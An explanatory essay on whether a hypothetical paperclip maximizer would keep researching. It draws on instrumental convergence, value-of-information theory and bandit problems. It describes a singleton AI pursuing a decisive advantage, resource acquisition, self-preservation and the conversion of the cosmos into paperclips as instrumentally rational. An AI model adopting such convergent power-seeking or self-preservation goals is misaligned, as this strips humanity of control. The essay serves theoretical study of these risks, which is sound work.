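# Would a machine with one fixed goal ever stop doing science? Diminishing returns to research for a paperclip maximizer

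## Why would a machine that only wants paperclips do science?

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical agent that always picks the action it expects to yield the most paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in a 2003 thought experiment, and it has become a standard example of a very capable machine with a goal that no human shares. Most of what is true of it is also true of any agent with one simple goal, such as counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi.

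The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives a more exact definition. The agent's utility (the quantity it acts to increase) is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. "Linear" means that the trillionth paperclip counts for as much as the first, so the agent never has enough. The agent doesn't have to calculate perfectly. It only has to prefer, whenever it has worked out the consequences of two actions, the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips.

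Turning planets and stars into paperclips would take physics, chemistry and engineering far beyond anything humans have attempted, so Yudkowsky expects the agent to do "whatever science is necessary" to build its technology optimally. But it may eventually reach a point where no more science is necessary. Writers disagree about whether the agent would then continue open-ended science and engineering or let research dwindle once its methods were close to the best possible. They disagree partly because they are answering different questions.

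### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it serves a final goal. Many people value knowledge in both ways. They study chemistry to make better batteries, and they also like knowing how the world works. A paperclip maximizer values knowledge only as a means to making more paperclips.

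Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, bases his account of such agents on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a machine could be much cleverer than any human and still want only paperclips. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have traits such as scientific curiosity. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) compares these shared means to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly every environment, so lineages with very different histories have repeatedly evolved it.

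Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about the idea before Bostrom, spoke of the "basic drives" of AI systems. Bostrom finds the word "drives" misleading because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people in modern societies have good reasons to do it. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer can have good reasons to do research without feeling any urge to do it.

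### How science serves the goal

Bostrom names five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection, and acquiring resources. The case for science rests mainly on cognitive enhancement and technological perfection.

Cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and more knowledge, helps an agent make decisions that are more likely to achieve its final goal. For the same reason, agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means. Bostrom thinks the incentive for cognitive enhancement is greatest when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent could gain a decisive advantage and shape the future of all the cosmic resources within reach. A paperclip maximizer's goal is unbounded, so if it were in that position, it would put a very high value on improving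 its own mind.

Technological perfection, at its simplest, is the search for more efficient ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs. Bostrom's examples are algorithms that let a software agent think faster on the same hardware, and engineering that lets an agent build more kinds of structure, more quickly and reliably, with less material and energy. For a paperclip maximizer, the relevant methods are those it uses to gather matter and energy and turn them into paperclips, here called its conversion technology. Raising the yield from raw matter by one percent produces one percent more paperclips from the agent's remaining stock, which is everything within reach that it has not yet turned into paperclips. Early on, the remaining stock may be most of the reachable universe, in which case even a tiny improvement is worth a great deal.

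Bostrom is most confident that the argument applies to a singleton, an agent that has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world by itself. He argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world as it prefers. Such technologies probably include von Neumann probes (spacecraft that repair and copy themselves) and some form of molecular manufacturing. From here on, the paperclip maximizer is also assumed to be a singleton, except where the argument involves rivals.

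### Knowledge that is not worth having

Bostrom qualifies both claims at length. His qualifications matter as much as the claims, because any limit on research has to come from them.

Bostrom notes that formal models define the value of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. This value, which excludes the resources spent getting the information, is never negative, and it is zero when the information will never affect a decision. Suppose the agent will dismantle a moon whatever it finds there. The history of the moon's craters, which might interest a human geologist, then has no value to the agent unless it bears on another decision. Bostrom adds that the models are idealized because they assume that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind.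 A paperclip maximizer meets the first assumption by definition, and a singleton has little to fear from other agents seeing into its mind.

Intelligence itself can be worth less than it costs. Thinking takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage and processing, so an agent might prefer to have less of both. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, and then attaches itself permanently. Cemented in place, it has less need for complex information processing, and it digests part of its own brain. (Academics, he remarks, can sometimes observe something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

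The sea squirt is a useful example of how research might end, but it makes that outcome look slightly more plausible than it is. A sea squirt has only one thing to find, a rock to attach to, and once attached it can never move again, so it no longer needs the organ it searched with. A paperclip maximizer has many things to find, and may not yet know what some of them are. If it gave up research, it would also give up the ability to notice that it had made a wrong choice.

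Some kinds of rationality also have no use in an agent's circumstances. By the "Dutch book" argument, someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. This gives an agent a reason to fix its beliefs only if it bets and expects to meet bookmakers who would exploit them. Otherwise, it loses little by leaving some incoherence alone, and it saves the effort of removing it.

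Bostrom lists further exceptions, most of which involve other agents. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. An agent might also want to stay ignorant to make a commitment believable, because others prefer it, or because ignorance of certain facts is one of its final goals. A lone paperclip maximizer has no independent advisers, no other agents to convince or please, and no wish to be ignorant. It will therefore forgo knowledge only when that knowledge cannot change its choices or would take more resources to acquire than it would bring in.

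### Technologies that are not worth developing

New methods also have to be worth the resources needed to invent them, learn to use them and fit them in with existing methods. The IEET commentary notes that an agent may have no inclination toward technological perfection if it can reach its goal with a less efficient method and save a lot of resources by doing so. Bostrom lists reasons why even a superintelligent singleton might not develop a capability. Some of these reasons apply more strongly to a paperclip maximizer than others.

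- *The singleton foresees no use for the capability.* This applies in full, and it probably rules out much of what human engineers work on. Better perfume makes no paperclips.
- *Development would cost more than it is worth.* Bostrom includes the case of an agent that discounts the future so steeply that investment does not pay. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer does not discount, since a second of a paperclip's existence counts the same in any era. Delay still has a small price, because a paperclip made later lasts for fewer seconds.
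- *Some final value requires the singleton to abstain.* The paperclip maximizer has only one final value, and it forbids nothing that yields more paperclips.
- *The singleton is unsure that it will remain stable.* It may then avoid technologies that could threaten its unity or make a breakup worse, as a world government might decline to develop tools that would help rebels. An agent spread over many star systems, whose parts need years to exchange a message, could have this worry. It would count against research into some weapons and in favor of research into keeping distant parts loyal.
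- *The singleton has bound itself by a strategic commitment.* This presupposes an earlier time when there was somebody to make a commitment to.

Bostrom adds that some current reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton. Much human research is a response to rivals, and an agent that knows it has no rivals can skip that research.

### From "useful" to "how much"

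So the agent has reason to do science and reason to be choosy about it, but neither reason determines how much science it will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews how philosophers currently state the convergence thesis. One formulation, from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, lists technological development alongside survival and resource acquisition as useful for almost any final goal. The paper distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue such goals from the much stronger claim that they would pursue them to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Most people sometimes pursue money, for example, but far fewer rob banks to get it. The paper argues that the stronger claim therefore needs a correspondingly strong argument.

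The paper is about power, but the same gap exists in arguments about research. If better technology helps an agent make paperclips, it does not follow that the agent will look for better technology forever, or that it will eventually stop.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes the convergence claim for power using decision theory. It concludes that the claim contains some truth but may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something substantive about its final goals. The claim predicts more for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. The paperclip maximizer is an easy case on both counts, because we know its final goal exactly and assume it has near-absolute power. If its research habits are still hard to predict, the difficulty must lie in the facts about nature and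 technology that it would be researching.

### Yudkowsky's prediction: prepare, then repeat

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes the best-known prediction that a paperclip maximizer's research would taper off. The essay is about human boredom and uses the maximizer for contrast. Any agent that learns as it acts must choose between exploration, which is trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, which is using the best option known so far. People get bored with exploiting from time to time and go exploring, but a rational agent need not work that way.

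Yudkowsky thinks boredom is only the human way of making an agent explore. Boredom evolved because it made people explore, but people now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. An agent without that desire would explore only as far as exploring helped it reach its goals, and a steady trickle of novelty is not the most efficient way to explore.

He then sketches how the maximizer would divide its resources. It would use some to think about more efficient ways to make paperclips or harvest stars, and the rest to harvest and manufacture. Manufacture might not begin until after a long phase of harvesting. The agent would always use the most efficient method found so far. At first, it would put a large part of its resources into preparing to work efficiently for the rest of time. Later, as further thinking brought smaller and smaller improvements, it would spend less time thinking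 and more time making paperclips.

He asks in parentheses whether older people tolerate repetition better because a new discovery is worth less to someone with less time left to use it. For the maximizer, the matter it has left corresponds to a person's remaining time. A better method discovered when half the matter is gone can improve only the other half. So research loses value both because improvements get smaller and because less matter remains to use them on.

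All this is a sketch of what Yudkowsky "would expect". He derives no rate of decline and does not say how long the preparation lasts. In support, he says that exploratory attempts will "usually" have less expected value than the best policy already found. That allows for exceptions, and the dispute is largely about how many there are.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a later online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument more boldly. It addresses the objection that a machine that only calculates would miss discoveries nobody could have calculated in advance, as when someone pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. The machine can treat such cases as data, estimate where unexpectedly valuable information tends to turn up, and adopt a policy for finding it, such as always investigating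 strange squawking from the bathroom and investigating discolored ground when that takes little effort. It would then explore as a curious person might, without wanting to know anything for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the most likely arrangement for a superintelligence, but they don't claim it is certain. They acknowledge that today's language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An agent like that would no longer be a pure paperclip maximizer.

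The supplement's main example is an agent that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and commands a billion galaxies. It cannot calculate the best cheesecake in advance, so it has to try them. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind once, until the expected gains from further trials were infinitesimal. Then it would switch "all at once" to turning all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, until the end of time. On this account, stagnant technology would not be a problem, because during the trials the agent would also have explored every technology with the slightest chance of helping.

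Yudkowsky and Soares choose cheesecake because its quality is vague, and contrast it with something crisply definable, such as titanium cubes. A paperclip is closer to a titanium cube. The agent has little to learn about its product and nearly everything to learn about the technology for converting matter into it, so the sentence about technology is far more important for paperclips than for cheesecake. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that sentence without showing that one galaxy, despite its enormous room for experiments, is large enough, or that a million years is long enough, to learn everything that might help.

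### Three reasons to expect more research

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Tim Tyler argues that boredom is primarily a tendency to avoid sampling the same region of a search space repeatedly. In his view, any efficient searcher will behave this way while most of the space is unexplored. Yudkowsky's maximizer doesn't because, in the example, it has already exhausted its search space, so Tyler denies that efficient agents in general lack boredom.

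He writes elsewhere that a gold-mining agent will not get bored with digging holes, but will get bored with unprofitable research and turn to something else. He also doubts that an agent can finish exploring before it starts exploiting what it has learned, because learning how to expand through a galaxy requires experiments on the scale of a galaxy, which take a very long time. One might add that some of these experiments are hard to tell apart from the expansion itself, because the surest way to test whether a probe survives a voyage of ten million years is to send it.

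Yudkowsky later said in an interview that the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation has a convergent solution, which leads to a future that humans would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained, with some justification, that Yudkowsky gave little argument for this. But they disagree less than their tone suggests. Tyler accepts that an agent that has exhausted its search space repeats itself, and Yudkowsky accepts that an agent starting its search explores heavily. Apart from whether such a future would be worth anything, they disagree about how big the search space is, which logic alone can't settle.

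Jessica Taylor raised a different objection in 2022, suggesting that a paperclip maximizer's instrumental goals would include solving mathematical problems, studying its own history, engineering advanced technology, and playing games that resemble situations it might face, such as meeting aliens or a drift in the values of its own subsystems. Her argument relies on logical information, meaning facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not yet worked out, such as whether a theorem is true or who wins a complicated game. Taylor argues that ordinary reasoning about the value of information makes these facts worth gathering, because they may be relevant to unknown future situations. She predicted that one could write a great many books about the life of a paperclip maximizer that would be more interesting than all the books so far written on Earth.

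Yudkowsky answered that nobody would be there to appreciate any of it, which doesn't address Taylor's claim about information. Her claim introduces contingency research, which is useful only if some unlikely event occurs and which the cheesecake story leaves out. An agent could have perfected its paperclip factories and still not know what to do about aliens. The value of such research depends on how likely the events are and how much advance study would help, and Taylor didn't estimate either. Her prediction about the books also concerns a whole lifetime, so all of those books could be about the first million years.

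The last reason comes from Bostrom's discussion of resources. He imagines a superintelligence that cares about only one small region, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, which it could use to build computers to work out better uses for the planet and stronger defenses to protect it. Self-copying probes would make further resources increasingly easy to acquire. Bostrom writes that the superintelligence might well go on optimizing and adding safeguards indefinitely, even with "steeply declining returns".

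This is a respectable argument that diminishing returns need not end research, but it depends on the agent having no better use for its resources, and a paperclip maximizer does have one. The agent that cares only about its planet has no other use for a distant star, so it gains by using the star for calculation even if the calculation helps very little. The same is true of Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and then checks its count forever. A paperclip maximizer can always turn the star into paperclips instead, so a calculation is worthwhile only if it leads to more paperclips than that would. If returns decline steeply enough, further calculation will at some point lead to fewer.

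### Share, amount and kind

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the agent's research share (the fraction of its resources it devotes to research) falls. The second is whether its research amount (the absolute quantity of research) falls to zero. The third is whether any activity that remains still counts as discovery.

The agent could do more and more research while spending a shrinking share of its resources on it. Bostrom estimates that the volume within reach of an expanding wave of probes grows at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, so the volume grows roughly as the cube. The matter inside it grows less smoothly, because stars and galaxies come in clumps. Suppose that the agent's resources grow as the cube of time, but its research effort grows only in proportion to time. When the expansion has lasted ten times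 as long, the agent has a thousand times the resources and does ten times as much research, so the share spent on research has fallen to a hundredth of what it was. This pattern can't continue forever, because the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually puts all further matter out of reach, but it could last for a very long time.

The share of its resources that an agent devotes to research depends on the period measured. The cheesecake eater, with its billion galaxies, uses only about a billionth of its resources for exploration over its whole history. That is still an entire galaxy, vastly more than all human science to date has used. If the agent held only that one galaxy during its first million years, it devoted close to one hundred percent of its resources to research in that period.

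The amount of research can keep falling without ever reaching zero. Suppose it halves every century, from 100 units in the first to 50 in the second and 25 in the third. Some research happens every century, yet the total never exceeds 200 units. Real experiments have a smallest useful size, though, so research that declined this way would presumably stop once a century's amount was too small for one experiment.

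The positions look less opposed once these questions are separated. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay predicts that the share of time spent on science will fall, and neither Tyler nor Taylor really contests that. Tyler's objection concerns when the fall begins, and Taylor's concerns the amount of science done. The phrase "less and less time" leaves open whether that amount reaches zero. The cheesecake eater's permanent switch to exploitation suggests that it does, while Bostrom's endless safeguards suggest that it doesn't, at least for an agent with nothing better to do.

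The participants say least about what kind of activity remains. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* also describes an AI that pokes at its surroundings at random, investigates minor anomalies, and sets time aside for topics that seem unimportant, because experience has shown that the habit is useful in the long run. That habit does not obviously fit with a single permanent switch to exploitation. One way to reconcile them is to suppose that after the switch the agent only monitors, watching for departures from what it expects without seeking new knowledge. Recounting the same paperclips is monitoring, but working out strategies for a war with aliens who may not exist is discovery, even if nobody ever uses the result. Bostrom's safeguards include both kinds of activity, since inspecting a defense is monitoring and designing a better one is engineering.

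The agent might keep instruments trained on every star within reach and compare each reading with what its theories predict. This monitoring could take more matter than human science has ever used, but the agent will learn nothing new from it as long as the readings match the predictions. A single reading that does not match, and that a faulty instrument cannot explain, could give the agent a reason to start research again.

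## What is one more experiment worth to it?

A strange reading justifies another experiment only if the agent expects the experiment to bring in more paperclips than it uses up. The value of information, which is the difference in expected yield between deciding with it and deciding without it, has a simple formula:

value of information = Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ E(yield | a, k) − maxₐ E(yield | a)

Here *a* is an action, *k* is a possible result of the experiment, and P(k) is the probability the agent assigns to *k* beforehand. Seeing the result lets the agent pick the best action for each *k*, instead of having to pick one action to cover every case.

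### Two ways to make a paperclip

Suppose the agent has a million kilograms of rock left and knows two production methods. Method A always yields 100 paperclips per kilogram. Method B is new, and the agent gives it a 30 percent chance of yielding 130 per kilogram and a 70 percent chance of yielding 80. B's expected yield is 95 per kilogram, so without a test the agent uses A and gets 100 million paperclips.

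A perfect test would let the agent use B whenever B is good and A otherwise. The expected yield rises to 0.3 × 130 + 0.7 × 100 = 109 paperclips per kilogram, so the test is worth nine million paperclips. The agent should run the test if it uses less matter and energy than the agent would need to make that many paperclips. The same test would be worth nine paperclips if only one kilogram of rock remained.

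Most tests are sometimes wrong. Switching to B gains 30 paperclips per kilogram if B is good and loses 20 if it is bad, so the agent switches only if the probability that B is good is above 40 percent. If a test is right 80 percent of the time, a favorable result raises that probability from 30 to about 63 percent, and the agent switches. This test is worth 4.4 million paperclips. If a test is right only 60 percent of the time, a favorable result raises the probability to just 39 percent, so the agent would use A whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing.

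### Why free information never hurts

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't look must take the same action whatever the result. The first agent's expected outcome can't be worse, because it could also take that same action every time. The expected outcomes are equal when one action is best whatever the result, as with the 60 percent test.

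Frank Ramsey had reached the same conclusion before Good in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note left unpublished at his death in 1930 and first printed in 1990. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. Good also applied his theorem to evidence that an agent already has, treating a check of one's own records as another observation, worth making as long as it uses practically no resources. A paperclip maximizer with a billion years of old measurements in storage would have reason to search them for anything useful, but only while the likely benefit outweighed the resources the search used.

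The theorem requires that the agent have exact probabilities, revise them by the standard rule, and choose whatever has the highest expected value. It also requires that looking not change the facts on which the agent's success depends. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that can say only that B's chance of being good is between 20 and 60 percent. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim.

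An ideal paperclip maximizer with no rivals avoids most of these difficulties, because its probabilities are exact by assumption and nobody else reacts to what it learns. It could still have reason to refuse free evidence if it expected a later version of itself to misread the result.

Good's theorem does little to show that research would continue, because it allows the value of an experiment to be zero, and real experiments always use time and resources. Whether the agent keeps experimenting depends on how quickly the value of further experiments falls.

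### How quickly the value falls

In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) worked out what one more experiment is worth to an agent that can repeat the same kind of experiment as often as it likes. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses and a finite list of actions, and one action is best under each hypothesis. It decides in advance how many results, or "signals", to buy at a fixed price each. The signals are independent given which hypothesis is true, and no single signal is conclusive.

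Moscarini and Smith begin with the gap between what the agent would expect to gain if it were going to learn the truth and what it expects to gain after *n* signals. This gap comes entirely from mistakes. In the rock example, the agent loses 20 paperclips per kilogram if it uses B when B is bad, and 30 if it keeps using A when B is good. The gap is the sum of these two losses, each multiplied by the probability of that mistake.

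To see how the probability of a mistake falls, imagine the agent keeping a running score. Each signal moves the score toward one hypothesis or the other, by an amount that depends on how much more probable the signal is under that hypothesis. The agent chooses according to which side of a threshold the score ends up on. On average the signals point the right way, so after many of them the agent makes a mistake only if an unusually large number happened to mislead it. Mathematicians had already studied how rare such runs of bad luck are. Moscarini and Smith refined their results and found that for large *n*

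gap ≈ c · ρⁿ / √n

The constant *c* depends on the agent's initial probabilities and on how much its mistakes cost. The number ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how hard it is to tell the hypotheses apart with this kind of signal. If *f* and *g* are the probability densities of the signals under two hypotheses, ρ is the smallest value of the integral of fᵗg¹⁻ᵗ as *t* runs from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no test that is right a fraction *a* of the time has ρ = 2√(a(1 − a)). A test that is right 93 percent of the time therefore has a ρ of about 0.5, and one that is right 57 percent of the time has a ρ of about 0.99. (The exact formula for the gap excludes yes-or-no tests for technical reasons, but their mistakes become rare at the same exponential rate.)

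One more signal is worth as much as it narrows the gap, about c(1 − ρ)ρⁿ/√n. For large *n*, each signal is worth roughly ρ times as much as the one before it. The agent keeps buying until the next signal is worth less than its price. Because the value falls exponentially, the number of signals worth buying grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the stakes to the price.

Even an enormous increase in the stakes justifies only a modest amount of further testing. If the stakes become 10²² times larger while the price of a signal stays the same, the number of extra signals worth buying is about ln(10²²) / ln(1/ρ), where ln(10²²) is about 50.7. That is about 73 more signals if ρ = 0.5 and about 5,000 if ρ = 0.99. The √n in the formula lowers both figures slightly.

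When measurements take few resources, an agent that improved its instruments would also repeat its measurements less, if each one still took the same amount of resources. A more informative measurement settles the matter sooner, so the next repetition is worth less.

When there are more than two hypotheses, the pair hardest to tell apart determines ρ. In the long run, nearly all the remaining risk of a mistake comes from confusing those two, whatever the agent's goals or initial beliefs. A maximizer with a thousand candidate designs for a factory would quickly dismiss most of them and use its last experiments to distinguish between a few that behave almost identically.

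The agent therefore eventually stops researching any single question of this kind, but it has many questions. Higher stakes can make more of them worth asking, even though the logarithm limits how long the agent spends on each. For example, a refinement that saves one part in a trillion may be worth a thousand experiments when the remaining stock is a galaxy, but not even one when the stock is small.

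### Where the logarithm fails

Moscarini and Smith's result assumes the true hypothesis is already on the agent's list. If the agent has never considered that hypothesis, repeating the experiment may only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

The list of possible answers must also be finite, and in many engineering problems it isn't. Suppose the agent has to set the temperature of a furnace, and loses output in proportion to the square of its error. It has infinitely many temperatures to choose from, some of them arbitrarily close together. With n independent measurements, the expected loss typically falls as 1/n, much slower than exponentially. If the total stakes are S and each measurement uses resources worth p, the agent minimizes S/n + pn, so it makes √(S/p) measurements. Stakes 10²² times larger now justify 10¹¹ times as many measurements.

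Cripps (2024), in *The Asymptotic Cost of Complexity*, studies such problems in general. He measures a problem's complexity by its metric entropy, the logarithm of the smallest number of small balls of a given radius needed to cover the space of hypotheses. In a complex problem, this number grows very quickly as the balls shrink, because each finer level of detail adds many possibilities to rule out. Cripps shows that learning is then slower than exponential, and that the demand for information grows much faster than logarithmically as its price falls.

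One of his examples is close to the maximizer's situation. An agent faces a continuous range of technologies, each with its own unknown chance of producing a successful innovation, and can explore only part of the range. If the chance of success varies smoothly across the range, the agent can learn where to look from a moderate amount of data. It needs far more data if the chance changes sharply between similar technologies, because the best ones may then lie in many small, scattered pockets.

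The table shows what happens in three kinds of problem when the stakes grow 10²² times larger but each experiment still uses the same amount of resources. The last row illustrates a more complex problem, in which the loss falls only as 1/√n.

| Expected loss after *n* experiments | Research amount | Research share |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as ρⁿ/√n, with ρ = 0.5 | About 73 more experiments | Falls almost 10²²-fold |
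| Falls as 1/n | 10¹¹ times as many | Falls 10¹¹-fold |
| Falls as 1/√n | About 5 × 10¹⁴ times as many | Falls about 20 million-fold |

In all three cases, the share of resources that goes to research shrinks as the stakes grow, but the amount of research depends heavily on the kind of problem. Moscarini and Smith's theorem is therefore good support for the claim that research takes a shrinking share of a rich agent's resources, but much weaker support for the claim that the agent soon runs out of experiments worth doing.

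The model also assumes that each repeated signal is an independent draw. Real measurements often share a flaw. If every thermometer in the furnace reads ten degrees too high, a million readings will give the agent a very precise wrong answer. More readings can't distinguish "the furnace is hot" from "the thermometers read high", because both hypotheses predict the same readings. In Moscarini and Smith's terms, ρ equals 1 for that pair, a case they exclude. The agent needs a different kind of thermometer, and designing one is closer to what people usually mean by research. The model also treats testing as separate from production, although a real agent would learn from the paperclips it makes.

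The model also assumes that thinking uses no resources. The agent instantly works out what every signal implies, so it would never spend resources on proving a theorem. The model therefore leaves out Taylor's logical information. A real maximizer would have to spend resources on calculations as well as experiments, and might find that its old data had consequences it hadn't yet worked out.

### When the first step is worthless

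The results so far concern what happens after many experiments. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If a larger amount is worth something, the marginal value must rise at some point before it diminishes.

In the rock example, one test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, but two such tests are worth a million paperclips. Two favorable results together raise the probability that B is good to 49 percent, which is enough to make the agent switch. An agent that considered only the first test would have no reason to run it.

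Radner and Stiglitz studied information that can be gathered in any amount, such as through more or fewer hours of market research. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain the conditions under which the first bit of such information is worth almost nothing. The signals must become informative gradually as the agent gathers more, and the agent's best action must change gradually with its beliefs. An agent that has already chosen the best action for its current beliefs is like a climber at the top of a smooth hill. The ground there is nearly flat, so a small step to a slightly better spot gains almost no height. Likewise, the first bit of information changes the agent's best action only slightly, so acting on it gains almost nothing.

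This is consistent with Moscarini and Smith, whose theorem is about large samples and who acknowledge that small ones may be worthless. In many problems the value of information starts out flat, rises steeply, and then levels off as the agent approaches certainty.

It is less clear how often the flat start occurs. Chade and Schlee describe the conditions for it as strong, and show that it can disappear when the agent buys independent observations with normally distributed errors. They also construct a case with such observations in which every additional observation is worth more than the last, but this requires payoffs with no upper limit. A maximizer that can reach only a finite amount of matter has limited payoffs, so its returns must eventually diminish, though they could increase for a long time first.

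Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the flat start depends on how one measures information and who chooses it. He proves that if the agent can choose the most useful information of a given amount, even the smallest amount has positive value. In the rock example, the agent could replace its weak test with an experiment that usually reveals nothing but occasionally settles the question. Measured in bits, the 60 percent test carries about as much information as a 2.8 percent chance of running the perfect test, but that chance is worth about 250,000 paperclips and the weak test is worth nothing.

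Whitmeyer's result applies only if the agent can run such experiments with resources that match their information content. That may not be possible. To find out whether a probe survives a ten-million-year voyage, for example, the agent may have to collect weak evidence from many partial tests.

### Starting again after a stop

Suppose the maximizer has stopped doing research and checks from time to time whether to resume. If it considers only whether the next experiment would lead to more paperclips than it could make with the same resources, it may never resume, even when a longer program of research would produce a net gain. It has to compare whole programs, including long ones whose early steps achieve nothing by themselves.

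Research can therefore restart suddenly even when conditions change slowly. In the rock example, suppose the agent must order its 60 percent tests in one batch. If each test costs more than 500,000 paperclips, it orders none. If the price drops slightly below that, it orders two. It never orders exactly one, whatever the price. Chade and Schlee mention the same effect in markets, where demand for information jumps as its price changes and buyers avoid small quantities. A maximizer whose experiments were gradually getting cheaper could do no research for a very long time and then suddenly begin a large program.

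If the agent can run the tests one at a time, it can run the second only when the first is favorable, which happens 46 percent of the time. It then runs about 1.5 tests on average instead of two, and the plan is worthwhile if each test means giving up no more than about 685,000 paperclips. The first test still can't change which method the agent uses, but it shows whether the second test is worth running.

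Monitoring can also restart research without changing how the agent makes paperclips. Suppose routine monitoring produces one favorable signal about B, as informative as a 60 percent test. The probability that B is good rises to 39 percent, and the agent keeps using A. But another 60 percent test, which was worth nothing before the signal, is now worth about 2.2 million paperclips.

In some problems, a single worthless step does justify stopping for good. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) studies a decision-maker who learns in stages about a process that moves randomly between states. In some versions, new stages can keep adding value forever. In others, new information has no value after a certain point, and the paper proves that the first stage that adds nothing marks that point. The maximizer could rely on this rule only if it knew that its problem had this structure.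 The rock example doesn't, because its first test adds nothing and its second adds a million paperclips.

To restart research, the agent may also have to rebuild laboratories it has turned into paperclips. With a million kilograms of rock left, even the perfect test would not be worth running if rebuilding meant making ten million fewer paperclips. So before the agent dismantles its last laboratory, it has to consider how likely it is to need one again.

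## Can a rational agent stop exploring, and can it stop too soon?

An agent deciding whether to stop research usually can't be certain that it has already found the best method. Statisticians study this difficulty in its simplest form as the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). An agent faces several levers whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Each pull earns something and also gives the agent information about that lever, so exploring a doubtful lever means giving up the payoff of a more reliable one. Peter Whittle, a statistician, wrote in 1979 that the problem had exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

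### Two levers

Suppose a maximizer has ten pulls left. Lever A always produces 10 paperclips. Lever B is equally likely to be good or bad. A good B produces 30 paperclips half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 15, while a bad B never produces any. The maximizer will know that B is good as soon as it produces paperclips, but can never be certain that B is bad, however many pulls produce nothing.

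The first pull of B pays only 7.5 paperclips on average, but a payout would let the agent use B from then on. If *m* pulls remain and the probability that B is good is *p*, trying B is better than settling for A when

p ≥ 4 / (m + 5)

At the start *p* is 1/2 and the threshold is 4/15, so the agent tries B. A blank lowers *p* to 1/3, which is still above the new threshold of 2/7, so the agent tries B again. A second blank lowers *p* to 1/5, which is below the threshold, so the agent uses A for its last eight pulls. Pulling A gives no information about B, so *p* stays at 1/5 and the agent never has a reason to go back.

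A good B gives two blanks in a row a quarter of the time. The agent therefore has a one in eight chance of abandoning a good B, even though it reasons perfectly. With more pulls it is more persistent:

| Total pulls | Blanks before it abandons B | Chance that it abandons a good B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 64 |
| 1 million | 18 | 1 in 524,288 |
| 1 trillion | 38 | 1 in about 550 billion |

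Persistence grows only with the logarithm of the stakes, as in Moscarini and Smith's theorem. In every row, the expected loss from abandoning a good B is less than the ten paperclips that one pull of A produces. So a rich agent can stop too soon, but by its own estimate the risk is negligible.

That estimate depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with. If an agent with a million pulls gives B only a one in a million chance of being good, it will never try B. If B is in fact good, the agent will never learn this and will make about five million fewer paperclips than it could have.

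### The Gittins index

Agents in the bandit literature usually have unlimited pulls but discount the future. Under geometric discounting, a reward counts for a fixed fraction, such as 0.9, of the same reward one pull earlier. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a rule for choosing among any number of independent levers in this setting. The agent gives each lever a number, now called its Gittins index, and pulls the lever with the highest one.

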